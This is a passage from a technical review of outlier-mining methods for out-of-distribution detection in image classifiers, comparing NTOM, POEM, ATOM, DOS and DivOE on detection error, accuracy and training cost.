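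Zhu and colleagues also compared DivOE with random outliers, NTOM and POEM when only 50,000, 40,000 or 30,000 outliers were available. DivOE had the lowest FPR95 at every pool size on both CIFAR datasets. This supports using DivOE with small pools, but it doesn't test a distant pool, since removing outliers also reduces variety and may leave some near the boundary. Testing distance would mean replacing the candidates closest to the ID data with the same number from further away.

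With the full Tiny ImageNet pool, the selection rule made little difference. When Zhu and colleagues trained with the energy loss, the FPR95 of NTOM and POEM was within 0.4 points of random selection's on CIFAR-10 and within 1.4 points on CIFAR-100. Adding DivOE's perturbations to random, greedy or posterior selection lowered FPR95 by roughly 1.5 to 3 points. These results fit the idea that the pool had few useful outliers left to find. But selection also made little difference when Zhu and colleagues used ImageNet as the ID data and the much larger ImageNet-21K as the pool, where a shortage of nearby outliers is less likely to be the reason.

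DivOE cannot compensate for an outlier pool that is very far from the ID data. Zhu and colleagues state that the original outliers should not lie far from ID samples, and that the perturbation has to be large enough to change them meaningfully. More distant outliers need larger perturbations, but the benefit disappeared when they made the perturbations very large. Their theorem, which adapts POEM's error bound, doesn't show how distant the outliers can be, because it assumes that perturbation brings them closer to the boundary.

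Moving an image towards the detector's boundary also doesn't make it look to a person like an ID class. Zhu and colleagues note that the altered images keep their original content even when the noise is plainly visible. A perturbed photo of a beach still shows a beach, so the network may learn little about school buses from it. The CIFAR test sets Zhu and colleagues use contain textures and scenes but no near-OOD images, where a lack of nearby outliers in the pool should matter most.

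## What does mining cost in accuracy and computation?

In most published tests, replacing random outliers with mined ones changes classification accuracy on ID images by about a percentage point or less, and the choice of outlier loss affects accuracy more. The main exception is POEM with a small pool, where accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 12 points below that of an ordinary classifier. Mining also lengthens training, which takes roughly one and a half times as long with NTOM as with random outliers, twice as long with POEM and four times as long with ATOM.

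### Plain and end-to-end accuracy

Plain accuracy is the share of ID test images that the classifier labels correctly, whether or not the detector accepts them. End-to-end accuracy is the share that the detector accepts and the classifier labels correctly.

End-to-end accuracy depends on which ID images the detector rejects. Suppose a classifier labels 940 of 1,000 ID images correctly and the detector rejects 50 of the 1,000. End-to-end accuracy stays at 94% if the classifier mislabelled all 50, but drops to 89% if it labelled all 50 correctly.

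Chen and colleagues report both measures, with thresholds that reject 5.01% of ID images.

| Method | CIFAR-10: plain / end-to-end (%) | CIFAR-100: plain / end-to-end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network, softmax confidence | 94.39 / 91.76 | 75.05 / 73.87 |
| Outlier exposure, uniform loss | 94.79 / 91.86 | 75.28 / 73.74 |
| SOFL (random outliers, several rejection classes) | 95.11 / 91.60 | 74.37 / 72.62 |
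| ACET (perturbed random outliers) | 91.48 / 88.61 | 74.43 / 72.72 |
| ATOM | 95.20 / 91.33 | 75.06 / 72.72 |

ATOM's plain accuracy is at least as good as the standard network's on both datasets, but its end-to-end accuracy is lower because it rejects more images that it had labelled correctly. On CIFAR-10, the standard network rejects 5.01% of ID images. Correctly labelled images make up 2.63 points of that, which is the gap between its two accuracies, and mislabelled images make up the other 2.38. So 48% of its rejections remove an error, compared with only 23% of ATOM's. Among the ID images that each system accepts, ATOM mislabels 3.9% and the standard network 3.4%.

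Softmax confidence is low when a classifier splits its probability between two ID classes, which is also when it is most likely to be wrong. A rejection class's score depends instead on how much an image resembles the outliers. A blurry photo of an animal that could be a cat or a dog may look nothing like an outlier, so ATOM accepts it and may mislabel it.

Mining probably causes only part of this difference. The table has no row for NTOM, but it does include SOFL, which also uses rejection outputs but trains on random outliers. On CIFAR-10, 30% of SOFL's rejections remove an error, so most of the fall from 48% to 23% occurs without mining. On CIFAR-100, the share is 76% for the standard network, 65% for SOFL and 53% for ATOM, so about half of the fall occurs without mining. SOFL also differs from ATOM in its training schedule, and every figure comes from a single run.

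End-to-end accuracy is only comparable between detectors that reject the same share of ID images. ROWL, an older method that gives a yes-or-no answer instead of a score, has the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 93.18%, because it rejects only 1.04% of ID images, but it also accepts 25.03% of OOD inputs.

Whether ATOM's lower end-to-end accuracy matters depends on how many inputs are OOD. Compared with outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, ATOM handles 0.53 points fewer ID images correctly and 1.97 points more unaltered OOD images. If every error counts equally, ATOM makes fewer errors overall when the OOD share π satisfies

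1.97π > 0.53(1 − π)

which means π must be above about 21%. On CIFAR-100, where ATOM's advantage in detection is much larger, the break-even share is about 6%. Attacks on the detector would lower both figures, since outlier exposure has almost no defence against them.

### Separating the outlier loss from the selection rule

Comparing a mined detector with an ordinary classifier mixes the effect of mining with the effect of the extra loss used to train the detector. The rows for random outliers make it possible to separate the two. The table combines plain accuracy on CIFAR-100 from Ming and colleagues with the reruns Jiang and colleagues report in *DOS*.

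| Outlier loss and selection | Ming and colleagues, ImageNet-RC | *DOS*, ImageNet-RC | *DOS*, TI-300K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 74.05 | 75.6 | 75.6 |
| Uniform, random | 74.25 | 73.7 | 74.4 |
| Rejection class, random | – | 74.9 | 75.1 |
| Rejection class, greedy (NTOM) | 73.86 | 74.8 | 74.6 |
| Rejection class, DOS | – | 74.1 | 75.5 |
| Energy, random | 72.39 | 72.7 | 68.7 |
| Energy, POEM | 73.41 | 72.4 | 63.4 |

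With a rejection class, training on outliers lowers accuracy only slightly, whether they are mined or random. Random outliers lower it by 0.7 points with ImageNet-RC and 0.5 with TI-300K, and greedy mining lowers it by a further 0.1 and 0.5 points. DOS is 0.8 points less accurate than random selection with one pool and 0.4 points more accurate with the other. Most of these differences could be due to chance, because CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 75% therefore has a standard error of about 0.4 points.

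The energy loss lowers accuracy more. In Ming and colleagues' tests, using it with random outliers lowered accuracy by 1.66 points. Mining outliers with POEM recovered 1.02 of those points, which left accuracy 0.64 points below the ordinary classifier's. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 94.39% without outliers, 92.92% with random outliers and the energy loss, and 93.49% with POEM. NTOM, which doesn't use the energy loss, had an accuracy of 94.11%.

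The reruns don't confirm that POEM protects accuracy. With ImageNet-RC, its accuracy was 0.3 points lower than with random outliers and the same loss. With TI-300K, the energy loss lowered accuracy by 6.9 points and mining lowered it by another 5.3, a little under half of the 12-point drop. With a small pool and its default settings, POEM can reduce accuracy far more than the original paper suggests, though false outliers may also have contributed to the drop.

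The gradient of the energy loss could explain why the loss hurts classification. The derivative of the energy with respect to the logit for class c is −p(c), so when an ID image's energy is above the margin m_in, the penalty raises each logit in proportion to its class's current probability. The leading class's logit therefore rises most, even if that class is wrong.

Suppose the network gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat". The classification loss alone pushes the dog logit down by 0.7 and the cat logit up by 0.7, which closes the gap between them by 1.4. If the image's energy is 5 above the margin and the energy loss has a weight of 0.1, the energy loss pushes the dog logit up by 0.1 × 2 × 5 × 0.7 = 0.7 and the cat logit up by 0.3, so together the two losses close the gap by only 1.0.

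Outliers that resemble ID images could make this worse. Raising their energy also tends to raise the energy of similar ID images, which keeps the penalty active. Neither paper tests this explanation.

Results on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, also suggest that the training method affects accuracy more than whether it mines outliers. Wang and colleagues report 86.37% accuracy for standard training, compared with 85.12% (MCD), 85.01% (MixOE) and 67.94% (UDG) for three methods that train on real outliers. They argue that making the main classifier accommodate varied outliers can reduce its ID accuracy. Their own method, BootOOD, shifts much of that task to a small extra output branch used only in training, and its accuracy was 86.60%.

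### Harm on shifted images of known classes

Training on outliers can also make a deployed classifier less accurate on known objects in unfamiliar conditions, such as a truck in fog or a drawing of a cat, because it teaches the classifier to be unsure about a large range of unfamiliar images. Testing only on images from the same source as the training data may not reveal this loss.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 normally and another with outlier exposure, using the uniform loss and an outlier set called TIN-597. Outlier exposure improved detection on most test sets of unfamiliar classes, but it lowered accuracy by over 10% on shifted images of the known classes and also reduced it on ordinary in-distribution images.

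Li and colleagues did not test mining, and there are arguments both ways about its effect. Hard outliers share more features with ID images than random outliers do. A truck in fog probably has more in common with a school bus than with a beach, so training on many school buses as outliers could make the classifier less sure about the truck.

The rejection class used by NTOM and ATOM might do less harm, though. The uniform loss trains the network to give every ID class the same probability on an outlier, whereas a rejection class only has to score higher than the ID classes. The network can therefore still rank "truck" above "cat" on an image it rejects. This would protect plain accuracy but not end-to-end accuracy, since the detector could still reject the foggy truck.

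Measuring accuracy and rejection rates on shifted images for detectors trained with NTOM, POEM and random outliers would settle the question. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) already provides a suitable test, called full-spectrum detection, which evaluates OOD detection and generalisation to shifted images together. It found this a significant challenge for all current approaches. Data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the ID images, improved detection in both the standard and the full-spectrum tests.

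### Counting the passes in an epoch

The extra computation is easiest to estimate in forward passes. Scoring an image takes one. Training on an image counts as three, as does each attack step, because both need gradients.

For ATOM on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, one epoch consists of:

| Step | Images | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ID images and outliers | 150,000 | 450,000 |
| Scoring candidates | 400,000 | 400,000 |
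| Five attack steps on half of the outliers | 50,000 | 750,000 |
| **Total** | | **1,600,000** |

Training on the same number of random outliers requires only the computation in the first row. By this count, NTOM takes 1.9 times as much computation as training on random outliers, and ATOM takes 3.6 times as much. The figure for attack steps may be somewhat high, since an attack needs gradients only for the pixels and efficient software can skip computing gradients for the network's weights.

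The computation needed for scoring depends on how many candidates there are, not how many the method selects. In POEM's setup, each epoch trains on 50,000 ID images and 50,000 outliers, which takes the equivalent of 300,000 forward passes. Scoring 400,000 candidates adds another 400,000, more than the training itself.

### Measured training times

| Method | Chen and colleagues (hours) | Ming and colleagues (hours) |
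|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no outliers | 2.5 | – |
| Random outliers | 5 | 5.0 |
| NTOM | – | 7.4 |
| POEM | – | 10.3 |
| POEM with early stopping | – | 7.9 |
| ACET | 17 | – |
| ATOM | 21 | – |

NTOM takes less time in practice than the number of passes suggests. By that count, it should take 2.3 times as long as random outliers in POEM's setup, but it took 1.5 times as long. Over 100 epochs, training on 10 million images took 5.0 hours, and scoring 40 million candidates added 2.4 hours. Scoring an image therefore took about an eighth as long as training on it, rather than the third assumed by the pass count. Chen and colleagues note that scoring can run fully in parallel. It also doesn't need to store the intermediate results that a backward pass uses, so the hardware can process larger batches.

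Training with ATOM takes 4.2 times as long as with outlier exposure, which is longer than predicted. Most of the extra time probably goes into perturbation, since ACET perturbs random outliers without ranking them and still took 17 hours. The five attack steps must run one after another on only 64 images at a time, which uses a graphics processor inefficiently.

These ratios are rough because both papers describe their times as estimates. For both SOFL and another method, CCU, the times are the same in the two papers even though the papers describe different batch sizes, so some of the later paper's figures may come from the earlier one.

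POEM took 2.9 hours longer than NTOM, which Ming and colleagues attribute to keeping track of the uncertainty in the model's parameters. The regression itself should take little computation. With 400 features and 200,000 stored examples, forming the precision matrix takes about 200,000 × 400² = 32 billion multiplications. A network of this kind needs a few hundred million for one small image, so forming the matrix takes about as much computation as scoring a hundred images. The extra hours more likely come from computing, storing and moving the features, and a better implementation might save some of that time.

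None of these methods makes the deployed detector noticeably slower. Chen and colleagues report that evaluation takes four hours with either ATOM or outlier exposure. POEM discards its mining branch after training, and NTOM's network has just one extra output.

### What early stopping saves

Ming and colleagues saved 2.4 hours of POEM's training time by switching off mining and the posterior updates partway through, then continuing to train normally. AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell from 97.79% to 97.33%, a decrease they call marginal. But training with randomly selected outliers already reaches 96.68%, so the shortcut loses about two fifths of POEM's advantage over random selection.

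In the same paper, training with three times as many random outliers took 8.9 hours and gave an AUROC of 97.18%, while POEM with early stopping took 7.9 hours and reached 97.33%. That lead of 0.15 points is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.17 between full POEM runs. Full POEM has a clearer lead but takes 1.4 hours longer than training with the tripled random sample. Ming and colleagues don't report the early-stopping version's FPR95, the measure on which extra random outliers helped least.

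### The cost of clustering

DOS scores and clusters its candidates during every batch. On CIFAR-100 with TI-300K, clustering takes 0.046 of the 0.384 seconds per batch, or 12%. A run of 100 epochs has about 78,000 batches and takes a little over eight hours, including about one hour of clustering. The 12% doesn't include computing the candidates' features and scores. If each batch has about 384 candidates, that takes about as much computation as training on the batch's 128 images.

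Clustering is much slower on ImageNet-10, at 4.5 seconds per batch, probably because the pool is so large. The ID set has roughly 13,000 training images, or about 200 batches per epoch, and spreading the images of 990 classes over those batches gives more than 6,000 candidates per batch. Over 100 epochs, clustering alone would take around 25 hours. Two alternative clustering algorithms took about four minutes per batch, or nearly two months for a full run, and Jiang and colleagues report no detection results for them.

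Jiang and colleagues argue that faster convergence makes up for the time spent clustering. Their detector's AUROC levels off early, which makes a shorter run plausible but doesn't show that it would work as well. The learning rate in these runs falls at epochs 75 and 90, and classification accuracy usually improves after such drops, so stopping early could save time but leave the classifier less accurate. They plot AUROC for the early snapshots but don't report classification accuracy for them.

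### Tuning the skip fraction

Published training times usually cover one run with settings already chosen. To choose the skip fraction q, Chen and colleagues trained ATOM with five values for each ID dataset. At 21 hours per run, this search takes 105 hours of training for one CIFAR dataset. That is enough time to train 21 detectors with ordinary outlier exposure, and so to try several losses and pools. At the speed Ming and colleagues report, the same search for NTOM would take 37 hours, more than three times as long as one POEM run.

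Skipping the search for q is reasonable when the pool contains few false outliers, since q = 0 worked best with such pools. POEM avoids this search, but its published training time includes no search over its own settings (the noise variance and the prior). DOS sets the number of clusters equal to the batch size, which Jiang and colleagues did not tune.
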